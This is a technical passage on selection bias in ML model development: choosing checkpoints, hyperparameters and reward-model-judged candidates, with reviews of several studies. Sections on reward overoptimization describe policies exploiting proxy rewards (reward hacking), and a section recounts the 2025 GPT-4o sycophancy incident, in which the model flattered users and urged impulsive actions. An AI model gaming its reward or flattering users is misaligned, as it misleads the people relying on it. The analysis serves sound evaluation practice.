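*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* provides the most direct evidence on checkpoints. Chang, Zhang and Wu used validation examples to choose a checkpoint from each completed training run, then scored it on test questions not used in the choice. Their original 75 runs covered 24 combinations of model, task and training method. The models had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and the tasks were mathematics problems and commonsense questions.

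They compared three selection rules. Generated accuracy picks the checkpoint that generates the most correct answers to the validation questions. Checkpoint agreement, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers, picks the checkpoint that most often gives the same answer as the majority of the run's checkpoints. The third rule picks the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

The table gives their results in percentage points of test accuracy, with 95% intervals in brackets. The mathematics rows cover 60 runs and compare validation sets of 32 examples with sets of 305 to 313. The commonsense rows cover 12 new runs and compare sets of 32 with sets of 1,024.

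| Task and rule | Gain from more validation examples | Gain over validation loss | Gain over the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, generated accuracy | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Mathematics, agreement | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Mathematics, validation loss | +0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |
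| Commonsense, generated accuracy | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| Commonsense, agreement | +0.27 (0.17 to 0.37) | +1.08 (0.50 to 1.50) | +0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |
| Commonsense, validation loss | +0.42 (−0.22 to 1.13) | – | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

More validation data improved both selection rules based on generated answers, and both clearly beat validation loss, but neither showed a gain over keeping the last checkpoint. With 32 mathematics examples, selecting by the accuracy of generated answers gave checkpoints that were on average 0.31 points worse than the last one, though the interval for this difference also includes zero. With about 310 examples it matched the last checkpoint, so the extra examples mostly removed a loss that selection had caused.

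The authors warn that an interval containing zero does not prove that the two choices are equally good. It does limit the gain a developer can expect, and in these mathematics runs an average gain of more than about a third of a point is unlikely. The result also varied by model and task. Selecting by generated accuracy beat keeping the last checkpoint in 9 of the 19 combinations and lost in 10, about what a coin toss would produce.

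The commonsense runs are stronger evidence than the mathematics results because Chang, Zhang and Wu fixed the procedure before training and chose the checkpoints before scoring the test questions. The mathematics results come from reanalyzing runs they already had. The researchers also tried a larger GSM8K validation pool, with 1,024 distinct questions, on 12 of the existing runs. Choosing the checkpoint by generated accuracy beat keeping the last one by 0.35 points, with an interval of −0.36 to 1.34, so a useful gain remains possible on that task.

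The best and worst checkpoints differ by a median of 3.5 points, yet there is little to gain from selection, partly because some of that gap is noise. If 11 equally good checkpoints with 70% accuracy answered the 1,319 questions of the GSM8K test set and disagreed as often as typical pairs of models do, chance alone would put about 2.8 points between the best and the worst. Checkpoints from one run probably disagree less, so their chance gap is smaller. Early, undertrained checkpoints account for some of the rest, and a developer can avoid those without a validation set.

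Chang, Zhang and Wu measured the inflation directly with their split-half test. They picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half of the test questions and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. The pick beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on the half used for choosing but by only 0.05 (interval −0.22 to 0.34) on the other half, so nearly all of the apparent gain was inflation. Both halves came from the same source, so a mismatch between validation and test questions can't explain the difference.

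The last checkpoint may have done so well because of the training schedule. All the original runs lowered the learning rate steadily towards zero, which makes the final checkpoints similar to one another and gives the last one the benefit of all the training. Selection could help more when the learning rate is constant or the run continues far too long.

### Validation loss and task scores

The noise in a score is only one reason why selection can fail. The signal may also measure something other than what the developer wants. If the signal and the true quality are jointly normal across candidates, the winner's expected true lead is

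true lead = κ_K × s × ρ,

where s is the real spread in quality and ρ is the correlation between signal and true quality. For an unbiased score with independent noise, ρ is the square root of the reliability, which gives the earlier formula again. In the illustration it is 0.42. A signal with no noise at all but a correlation of only 0.2 would give a true lead of about 0.6 points, half as much as the noisy accuracy score.

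More validation examples reduce the noise, which brings ρ closer to a ceiling, the correlation the signal would have with quality if the developer could measure the signal perfectly. For validation loss the ceiling can be low. In the mathematics runs, going from 32 examples to the full pool made selection by validation loss only 0.05 points better, which left it 0.70 points behind the last checkpoint. When Chang, Zhang and Wu kept only every second, third or fourth checkpoint, choosing by validation loss still lost between 0.57 and 0.84 points.

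The drop in accuracy can be much larger. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) describes training a small model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, using demonstrations from a larger model. The researchers saved a checkpoint after every epoch, which is one pass through the training data. Validation loss on demonstrations for 818 held-out tasks reached its minimum after about one epoch and then rose, the usual sign of overfitting, but the share of questions answered correctly kept rising for several more epochs. In 10 of the 11 runs with a recorded loss curve, the checkpoint from the first epoch had the lowest loss, while the checkpoint with the best task score always came from the third epoch or later. Choosing by validation loss, or stopping when it rose, would have lowered the task score by between 2.1 and 6.7 points, with a median of 3.9.

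Those figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same 3,000 questions to find the best checkpoint and to measure its advantage. With accuracy near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Even with independent errors, picking the best of seven equally good checkpoints would inflate the winner's score by only about 1.2 points, so most of the median gap must be real.

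The same scores also support keeping the last checkpoint by default. The researchers list them epoch by epoch for 12 runs trained on full demonstrations. The last checkpoint scored 0.3 points below the best on average and never more than 1.2 points below, before correcting the best score for inflation. Selecting by validation loss would have given a score several points below the best.

The loss is misleading because it measures how much probability the model gives to one reference answer, word by word. A mathematics problem can have many valid solutions, so a model may give the reference solution low probability and still reach the right result another way. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word), so it ranks checkpoints in the same order as the loss. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning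 Tasks*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems and found that its perplexity on test questions rose sharply while its accuracy stayed level. They saw the same pattern in code generation and science questions.

Yet their work also gives a reason for caution about choosing checkpoints by accuracy. They compared the checkpoints after 3 and 10 epochs. On GSM8K, which resembles the training data, the later checkpoint was slightly more accurate (76.4% against 75.6%). On six mathematics benchmarks further from the training data, it was 2.1 points less accurate on average (58.1% against 60.2%), and it lost more accuracy when the researchers added a harmless opening phrase to the prompts. A developer who chose by GSM8K accuracy, or who kept the last checkpoint, would have ended up with the less robust model.

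This evidence comes from a single pair of checkpoints, and the later one did better on one of the six distant benchmarks. It still shows that the right signal for selection depends on what the developer counts as true quality. If users will ask questions unlike those in the validation set, accuracy on that set is a limited guide to quality for them, and the remedy is to add some questions like theirs to the selection set.

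### Checkpoints from reinforcement fine-tuning

Developers often consider selection more important in reinforcement learning because performance can jump up and down during training. Selection is more worthwhile when the real differences between checkpoints are larger. But the training reward is a poor guide to these differences, since the model may be learning the quirks of its training questions. If the score comes from a learned reward model, its error can also grow during training.

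Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, compared several rules for selecting a checkpoint, including keeping the last one, choosing by the average training reward over the preceding 100 steps, and choosing by the average reward on a separate validation set. They trained three models, each with at most about a billion parameters, on three sets of mathematics problems, with three random seeds per combination. They saved ten checkpoints per run and tested the chosen ones on four mathematics benchmarks.

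Selecting checkpoints by validation reward did no better than keeping the last one. The last checkpoint scored about a quarter of a point higher on average across the 36 reported combinations of model, training set and benchmark. The benchmarks were different from the validation sets and mostly harder, so this is partly another case of selecting on a signal that measures the wrong thing.

Nguyen and colleagues propose their own rule, which uses only the training logs. It ranks the questions from the most recent training steps by the model's uncertainty, measured by how little probability the model gave to its own answers. It then averages the reward on the most uncertain few per cent. They reason that easy questions no longer distinguish one checkpoint from another. The rule needs almost no extra computation, because training already produces all the numbers it uses.

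The rule beat the last checkpoint by about 1.2 points on average over the 36 combinations, but the gain was uneven. It was 1.5 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 2.8 on AMC 2023, and 0.4 and zero on the other two benchmarks. The researchers chose the percentage of questions to keep by trying values from 1 to 20 and taking the one with the highest accuracy on MATH-500, separately for each combination of model and training set. The MATH-500 result therefore contains the kind of inflation that the rule is meant to avoid. Most of the remaining advantage comes from AMC 2023, which has only 50 problems, so each one is worth two points. The evidence for the rule is promising but weak, and it may not carry over to models hundreds of times larger.

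### Overtuning in hyperparameter searches

A search over hyperparameters tries settings one after another and keeps the best validation score so far. The setting in the lead changes whenever a new one scores better. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, ask whether the search has ever held a better setting than the one it ends with. They define overtuning as

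overtuning = test error of the current leader − lowest test error of any leader so far.

A search can have plenty of inflation without overtuning. Unlike selection regret, overtuning ignores settings that never led.

Relative overtuning is overtuning divided by the largest improvement that any leader achieved over the starting setting, which allows comparison across tasks. Suppose a search starts at 30% error, has a leader at 24% along the way and finishes at 27%. It has lost 3 of the 6 points it had gained, so its relative overtuning is 0.5. If it finishes at 31%, relative overtuning is 7/6, or about 1.2. Any value above 1 means that the search ended with a worse setting than it started with.

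Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven public collections of tuning runs, which recorded both validation and test results. About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning. In 70% the search lost less than a tenth of its possible improvement, and in about 10% it finished worse than it had started. One collection showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs had some and more than 15% finished worse than they had started.

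These percentages leave out the 38.5% of runs in which no leader improved on the starting setting by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had to exclude them because relative overtuning divides by the improvement. But the excluded runs include every one in which all later leaders were worse than the start, so the 10% is not the share of all searches that did harm. When a search starts from a randomly drawn setting, that setting is also easier to beat than a well-chosen default would be.

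Although 40% of the searches overtuned, searching can still help on average. Overtuning is defined in hindsight, since nobody running the search could have known which earlier leader was better on the test data. In the illustration with 20 candidates, the winner is on average 1.2 points better than the first candidate, but worse about a quarter of the time. The frequency of bad outcomes measures the risk of a single search, but whether to run one depends only on how the average gain compares with the default's head start.

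To see what makes overtuning more likely, Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 14,400 random searches of 500 settings each. The searches covered four learning methods, with 500, 1,000 or 5,000 observations.

- **Search length.** Longer searches overtuned more often, but the effect levelled off well before the end.
- **Data size.** With 5,000 observations instead of 500, the odds of overtuning were nearly halved.
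- **Cross-validation.** Compared with a single split into training and validation data, five-fold cross-validation cut the odds by about a quarter. Repeating it five times with different splits cut them by 38%.
- **Metric.** Choosing by AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, doubled the odds compared with accuracy. Log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, raised them by a quarter, but when overtuning did occur it was less than half as large.
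- **Learning method.** The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method built from many decision trees, as for a simple linear model.

Most of this agrees with the noise formulas, since more data and repeated cross-validation both make the scores less noisy. The effect of the metric is more complicated. A continuous score such as log loss carries more information per example than a count of right answers, and it also lets small improvements change the leader. Log loss works well here partly because good probabilities are close to what the user wants in these classification tasks. The same kind of score failed for the generated answers of fine-tuned language models.

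### Alternatives to picking one winner

Keeping the last checkpoint takes no extra work and frees the selection set for other uses. Chang, Zhang and Wu, for example, held back 305 of 3,000 records for selection on the GSM8K task, and a developer who doesn't select could train on them instead. The last checkpoint's test score also isn't inflated by selection, as long as nobody looked at that score before deciding to keep the checkpoint.

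The obvious risk of keeping the last checkpoint by default is that a run may end badly. When Nguyen and colleagues trained Falcon3-1B on variations of grade-school problems, the last checkpoint averaged 16.3% on MATH-500, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points between seeds. Choosing by validation reward gave 18.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The wide spread of the last checkpoints over three seeds suggests that at least one run had deteriorated. Developers can guard against this by checking only whether the last checkpoint scores far below its predecessors. A fall of 20 or 30 points is obvious on 200 prompts, and a check that reacts only to such falls adds almost no inflation to the score. It would not catch the milder loss of robustness that Ruan and colleagues found after ten epochs. To guard against that, the developer has to set a sensible training length beforehand.

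Another option is to average each parameter across several checkpoints to make a new model, which takes as much compute to run as any one of them. If quality has a single smooth peak near the checkpoints and is a concave function of the parameters there, the averaged model is at least as good as the checkpoints are on average, and better if they are scattered around the peak. A developer who fixes in advance which checkpoints to average also avoids the winner's curse, because no checkpoint is chosen by its score.

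The argument guarantees only that the result is at least as good as the ingredients are on average, not that it beats the last checkpoint. Including early checkpoints can make the result worse. The argument also fails when the checkpoints lie on different peaks with a valley between them, as they may if they come from separate runs.

The evidence on averaging is encouraging but less direct than the evidence on the last checkpoint. Chang, Zhang and Wu did not test averaging themselves, but they cite Izmailov and colleagues, who reported in 2018 that averaging weights leads to better generalization, and Wortsman and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that averaging several fine-tuned models improves accuracy. Ruan and colleagues report that merging checkpoints reduces over-memorization, their name for high accuracy combined with high perplexity, which is a reason to try averaging when a run may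 have gone on too long. The developer should still compare the averaged model with the last checkpoint on a fresh set, since trying several ways of averaging and keeping the best would reintroduce selection.

For hyperparameters, the developer can also stop the search early. This saves computing time, but under the normal model there is little reason to expect a better result. If the settings come from the same distribution and the scores are unbiased and equally noisy, the winner's expected quality rises with every additional candidate. Stopping after 10 candidates instead of 20 reduces both the inflation of the winner's score and its true lead over the average candidate by 18%. Stopping improves the chosen model only if the later candidates are worse or their scores are noisier or more biased.

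Schneider and colleagues tested a stopping rule for Bayesian search, which uses earlier scores to predict which setting to try next. The rule ends the search when the expected further improvement is small compared with the noise in the cross-validation scores. In searches that overtuned, it reduced relative overtuning by about a quarter, which they describe as a small effect. The searches already used five-fold cross-validation, so there was little overtuning left to remove. They add that stopping too soon can miss better settings, and that the rule depends on estimating the cross-validation noise, for which no unbiased method exists.

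An older way to limit the search, proposed by Ng in 1997, is to estimate how many settings a developer can compare before the best score becomes misleading. The method uses that number to pick a setting at some percentile of the scores instead of the top one. According to Schneider and colleagues, on noisy artificial data this beats choosing the top-scoring setting, but it can be too cautious when there is little noise. It also requires extra computation and works only for settings drawn at random.

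## Selecting with a biased judge or reward model

Most of the methods described so far reduce noise, and they do nothing about an evaluator that is wrong in a consistent way. A candidate's score has three parts:

s_i = q_i + b_i + ε_i,

where q_i is the true quality, b_i the evaluator bias and ε_i the noise. The bias is the amount by which the score would still exceed the true quality if the developer could use unlimited items. More prompts reduce the noise but leave the bias exactly where it was.

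A bias that all candidates share equally, like the shared error from an easy batch of prompts, doesn't affect their ranking. Selection goes wrong when the bias differs between candidates. For example, a judge that favours long answers does little harm when all the models write answers of similar length, but it can determine which model is selected once one of them has learned to write answers three times as long.

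### A sweep of five penalty coefficients

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train five models, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last, then scores them with a judge. The numbers in this example are invented, and quality is measured in points relative to the model with the strongest penalty.

| KL penalty | True quality | Judge's bias | Judged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
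| Strong | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Medium | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Weak | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Weakest | −1 | 10 | 9 |

The medium penalty gives the best model, but the judged score keeps rising as the penalty weakens, so the developer picks the weakest penalty, which gives the worst of the five models. That model's inflation is 10 points, and the selection regret is 5 points.

A larger test makes this mistake more likely, because it reduces the noise that sometimes offsets the judge's bias. If errors are independent and the same size as in the earlier illustration (3.2 points with 200 prompts), the developer picks the worst model 55% of the time with 200 prompts, 78% with 800 and 96% with 3,200. The average true quality of the chosen model falls from about 0.9 with 200 prompts to −0.8 with 3,200.

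An unbiased measure leads to a much better choice with far less data. If human raters were unbiased and their scores were as noisy as the judge's, choosing by their ratings on 200 prompts would give an average true quality of about 3.1.

The formulas for noise don't detect bias in the judge. With 3,200 prompts, the estimated reliability of the judged scores would be about 0.95, because the calculation counts differences in bias as real differences in quality. The actual correlation between judged score and true quality across the five models is −0.02. Without the model with the weakest penalty, it would be 0.86, so a developer who had checked the judge on the other four models would have had good reason to trust it.

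### Why checkpoints and coefficients are especially exposed

A judge will often be about equally wrong about runs that differ only in their random seed. Its error is more likely to vary across checkpoints and penalty coefficients, because these differ in how hard training has optimized the model. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether they are good or the reward model overrates them. As training goes on or the penalty weakens, the model's answers move further from those on which the reward model learned people's preferences, and the reward model's error tends to grow.

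Extremal Goodhart effects, where the usual relationship between score and quality breaks down, can appear this way with only five candidates. If the five were equally good and the scores unbiased, noise on 200 prompts would inflate the winner's score by about 3.8 points. In the sweep, the judge's bias inflates it by 10 points even with unlimited prompts.

The danger is greatest when the same reward model both trains the candidates and chooses among them. A separate judge helps if it makes different mistakes. If both overrate long or confident-sounding answers, training against one also increases the bias in the other's scores.

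### Gold scores and proxy scores

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimized language models against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

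They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases they measured how far the optimized model had moved from the initial one by the KL divergence, and defined d as its square root. The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd),

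reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants that depend on such things as the size of the proxy. In the formula for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting value at d = α/β. Since d is a square root, four times the KL divergence that gives the best model is enough to lose the whole gain.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The formula also fit later experiments that they had not used to choose it, with n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their peak was higher and came at a larger KL divergence. More preference data generally helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

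The fall in the gold score distinguishes bias from noise, because under the normal selection model noise can flatten the gold score's rise but cannot reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart effects. Their example is a proxy that scores longer answers higher, a pattern that held in its training data but fails somewhere beyond it.

In their KL penalty experiment, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve. Choosing a coefficient would then be equivalent to choosing a checkpoint, and a sweep would find no better model than careful early stopping. They warn that this result may be especially sensitive to hyperparameters. They also found that the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, so the proxy score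 overstated the quality of runs with a penalty by more than it did for runs without one.

These experiments replaced human judgment with a model, and the gold and proxy models had the same architecture. They provide no evidence about errors in the labels, such as those made when raters reward answers that only look right.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with current models and asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of 1,000 user prompts, they sampled 600 answers and formed 300 pairs, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons.

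Their theory treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Let M be the number of comparisons, B the permitted KL divergence and p the chance that a given answer in the data is relevant to a new prompt. The gain in true reward is then at most

σ √(2 min{B, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The amount of data limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the new prompt, and the comparisons give no information about any other answer. The best possible gain is therefore about that of picking the best of 2pM normal draws, roughly σ√(2 log(2pM)). The limit from B is similar. Keeping the best of N answers moves the model by about log N nats, so a budget of B nats allows a choice from about e^B answers.

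Extra data helps slowly because the limit on the gain grows with the square root of a logarithm. Raising 2pM from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises that limit by only 41%. This form fitted the researchers' measured gains well, explaining between 97% and 99% of the variance. It still held when they added noise to the preferences and changed the optimization method.

The weakest penalty worth trying in a sweep depends on the data behind the reward model, and the useful KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The formula doesn't give the exact stopping point, because p is unknown in practice and the theory's upper and lower bounds differ by a constant factor. It also levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves fall. It describes how much the data can support, and a real reward model can do worse once training moves beyond its data.

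### A validation set that favoured a late checkpoint

The selection set can also introduce bias, even if all its labels are correct. In *RECURSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained an LLM judge to decide whether an answer satisfies each rule in a list. A copy of the judge, updated at every step, graded the judge's reasoning from 0 to 4, and this grade was the only reward. The researchers saved a checkpoint every ten steps for 200 steps, producing 20 candidates. They monitored training on 100 prompts with about 250 difficult rules and human-checked labels.

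The results for Qwen3.5-9B are accuracies in per cent, except in the last row, which gives the correlation with human ratings.

| Test | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set, difficult rules | 60.8 | 73.7 | 75.9 |
| Same prompts, all rules | 92.1 | 95.3 | 89.7 |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 82.5 | 85.9 | 82.9 |
| RubricBench (pairs of answers) | 76.0 | 79.1 | 77.8 |
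| ProfBench (professional tasks) | 73.1 | 74.7 | 71.5 |
| CheckEval (summaries) | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

At the end of training, accuracy on the difficult rules was higher than at step 130, but every other measure was lower. The checkpoint with the best validation accuracy was step 180. Its scores on the four outside benchmarks were on average 5.41 points below the best score any checkpoint reached on each benchmark. The average gap was 5.51 points for the last checkpoint and 1.20 points for step 130.

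Noise can't explain much of the 3.0-point decline, because HealthBench has 2,951 rules, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.7 points. Label errors don't explain it either, since people had verified the labels. The validation rules were mostly checks on format and instructions, in the same style as the training data, and higher accuracy on them stopped indicating better judging.

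The figure of 5.41 needs careful interpretation because the published averages add up only if 0.01 of correlation on CheckEval counts as one percentage point. On that scale, the summaries account for more than half of the gap between step 130 and the last checkpoint. The best checkpoint in hindsight also has an inflated score, so even a perfect selection rule would show some regret.

Liu and colleagues picked step 130 by tracking fidelity, F, alongside the judge's accuracy on the validation set, A. F is 1 minus the average error of the grades that the judge's copy gave, as a share of the scale. They combined the two as (A + 2F)/3, giving fidelity double weight because training depends on the difference between two grades, each with its own error. Accuracy and fidelity rose together until about step 130. After that, accuracy kept rising slowly while the share of grades that exactly matched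 the human-verified target dropped from 48.2% to 36.0%.

On a second model, Gemma-4-E4B, validation accuracy and the monitor both chose step 160, which had a regret of 0.49 points, compared with 0.95 for the last checkpoint. So the evidence that the monitor chooses better than accuracy comes from a single run. There is stronger evidence that accuracy on a narrow set can keep rising while wider performance falls, because five other measures declined together.

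### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed error

A reward model's errors may ruin selection if they are occasionally enormous, even if they don't become larger on average. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied models trained with a KL penalty to maximize a reward that equals true quality plus error. Their result depends on the tails of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. The probability of such errors falls faster than exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and slower than exponentially in a heavy-tailed one.

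If a reward model's error is light-tailed, the optimal policy's true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward with no more true quality than the model had before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

When quality and error are both normally distributed, a very high score is far more likely to come from a moderately good answer with a moderately lucky error than from an average answer with a gigantic error, so picking higher scores also brings higher quality. If the error is heavy-tailed instead, a very high score is more likely to come from an average answer with one gigantic error.

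Suppose the quality of answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge scores quality accurately except for about one answer in 10,000, which triggers a flaw that adds 20 to 200 points regardless of quality. The best-scoring of 100 answers has an average quality of about 2.5. Among 100,000 answers, about ten trigger the flaw, and the one with the largest bonus usually wins, so the winner's average quality is close to zero.

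The paper adapts a search method to measure the tails of existing reward models and finds them consistent with light-tailed error. This is reassuring about those models, but the paper warns that heavy-tailed distributions are common elsewhere and that future rewards could have them.

The reassuring half of the result assumes that the error is independent of true quality, and critics have objected that this is the assumption most likely to fail, because a proxy's errors are usually concentrated in certain cases. The result doesn't cover a judge that assesses ordinary answers well but misjudges a persuasive false one, or the coefficient sweep, where the judge's error grows steadily with optimization.

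Selection can fail even with light-tailed error if the error depends on quality. Suppose quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the judge's error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for answers within one standard deviation of average quality and zero for all others. If the error had a standard deviation of 2 for every answer, expected quality would be a fifth of the score and would grow without limit as the score rose. Removing the error for the best and worst answers makes the judge more accurate but makes strong selection work worse. Expected quality then levels off at 1 as the score rises, because the highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers with large errors.

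If error is independent of quality, picking high scores can at worst fail to improve quality. A model with independent error therefore cannot reproduce the last row of the coefficient sweep, where true quality falls below its level at the strongest penalty. For a developer choosing among 20 checkpoints, the tails matter mainly because training has already searched through a very large number of answers.

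### Flawed evaluators and fresh data

The earlier example of a straight line fitted to past treatments, which failed despite sample splitting, comes from *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. It shows how little ordinary accuracy checks can reveal. As the treatment t goes from 0 to 1, the true outcome rises in a straight line from zero to a peak y at t₀, then falls to zero at t = 1. With unlimited data spread evenly over this range, the best-fitting line through the origin has a slope of (1 + t₀)y/2. The analyst therefore picks t = 1 and expects an outcome of (1 + t₀)y/2, but the true outcome there is zero.

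If the peak is 10 and lies at 0.99, the analyst expects 9.95. The line's typical error over the whole range is only about 0.6, because it is badly wrong only in the last hundredth.

The paper then shows that even a model of the right form can fail if the analyst regularizes it by pulling its coefficients towards zero to keep them stable. Its example is a programme that settles refugees in one of two cities and has sent nearly all of them to city B. The data can't show whether a personal characteristic helps people find work anywhere or only in B. Regularization splits the effect between the two possibilities, so the model predicts a nonexistent benefit from matching people to cities. A second sample gives nearly the same split, so it seems to confirm the benefit.

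A simulated refugee assignment programme with 43 locations was designed so that no way of assigning refugees could beat random assignment. Evaluating the optimized assignments with a predictive model still showed employment gains of about 60%.

Using separate data for choosing and evaluating removes the winner's curse when an analyst compares a finite number of options by the plain average of their real outcomes, because each average is unbiased. This applies to checkpoints scored against known correct answers, provided the questions represent what the developer cares about. It does not apply to checkpoints scored by a learned reward model, because the average of its scores converges to true quality plus bias. A second reward model is not a safe check if it has the same design and learned from the same kind of comparisons, since it may well have the same bias.

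### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A release decision at OpenAI shows how several favourable measurements can all be wrong at once. The company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts, encouraging their anger and urging impulsive actions.

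OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

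The offline evaluations generally looked good, as did the A/B test of the new model with a small number of users. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed those impressions against the scores, released the model, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The choice was only between the update and the existing version, so picking the highest of many noisy scores can't explain the error. The metrics in these A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that training had just begun to reward. A larger test would have measured users' immediate approval more precisely, but not whether the answers they approved of were good for them. The testers' impressions were few and vague, but they had different errors from the A/B metrics.

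OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B results look good. It also said it would add evaluations for sycophancy. The account is the company's own early assessment and gives no figures, so it doesn't establish how much each change contributed.

### Signs of a biased evaluator

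The clearest sign that a judge's bias is affecting selection is a widening gap between its scores and a second measure over the training run or the sweep. A developer can check for this by scoring a few checkpoints from early, middle and late in the run with both. A constant gap doesn't affect the choice, but one that widens with training means that the judge's bias is growing. The checkpoint where the gap starts to widen is then a better guide than the one the judge scores highest. Gao and colleagues saw a widening gap between proxy and gold scores, and Liu and colleagues saw one between accuracy and the fidelity of the grades.

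The second measure's errors have to differ from the first's. Verified answers, human ratings or performance on a different kind of task may work, but another LLM judge may not if it has the same bias toward length and confidence. Human ratings can be costly, but the developer needs them for only a few candidates. In the sweep, the medium-penalty model is truly 5 points better than the weakest-penalty one. If the ratings are as noisy as accuracy scores typically are when two models answer the same prompts, that gap is about 1.5 standard errors with 200 prompts and about 3 with 800.

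Another sign is a winner at the edge of the tested range, such as the weakest penalty or the last checkpoint. This is weak evidence by itself. If five settings were equally good and the scores unbiased, one of the two end settings would win 40% of the time, and the last checkpoint of an ordinary fine-tuning run is often a good choice. A winner at the edge is more suspicious when the scores rise steadily all the way there, as the judged scores do in the sweep.

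With a biased judge, the usual practice of extending the range when the winner is at its edge makes matters worse, because a weaker penalty may produce a higher score from a worse model. Before extending the range, the developer should compare the winner with a candidate from the middle on the second measure. If no second measure is available, setting a limit on the KL divergence before looking at any scores at least prevents the selection from favoring ever larger departures from the starting model.

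## Reusing the same evaluation set or judge over many rounds

Most of the calculations so far concern a single choice among existing candidates. Developers usually score some candidates, use the results to decide what to train or write next, and then score the new candidates on the same items. This adaptive reuse can inflate scores far more than a single choice does.

### How the selection set leaks into new candidates

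Information about the selection set can reach the candidates even if nobody trains on it, for example through the choice of which runs to continue. Suppose a developer stops the low-scoring runs and starts new ones from the checkpoints of the remaining runs. Those runs scored higher partly because of luck on these particular items. The new models start from the same parameters, so they tend to get the same items right and keep some of that luck.

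Researchers who read the failed prompts carry more information from the selection set into training than researchers who see only the scores. Suppose six of the 200 prompts in a selection set ask for dates in an unusual format, and every candidate fails them. A researcher notices this and adds similar examples to the training data. The score can rise by three points, but if only one in 200 user prompts asks for such dates, true quality rises by at most half a point.

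An automated loop does the same without a researcher. It shows a language model some of the failed items, asks for a better instruction, and scores the new instruction on the same set, sometimes hundreds of times in a run.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who used the same holdout set to choose attributes and to test the resulting classifier. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Half the examples formed a training set and half a holdout set. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded one standard error in each. The kept attributes then voted on the label. With 500 of them, the classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set.

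About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass the check by luck alone. Their correlations with the label in the holdout set average about 0.015, so each is useless as a predictor on its own, but the votes of all 500 agree with the holdout labels about 63% of the time. Cross-validation would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data to pick the attributes and to test the classifier.

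### What the guarantees promise

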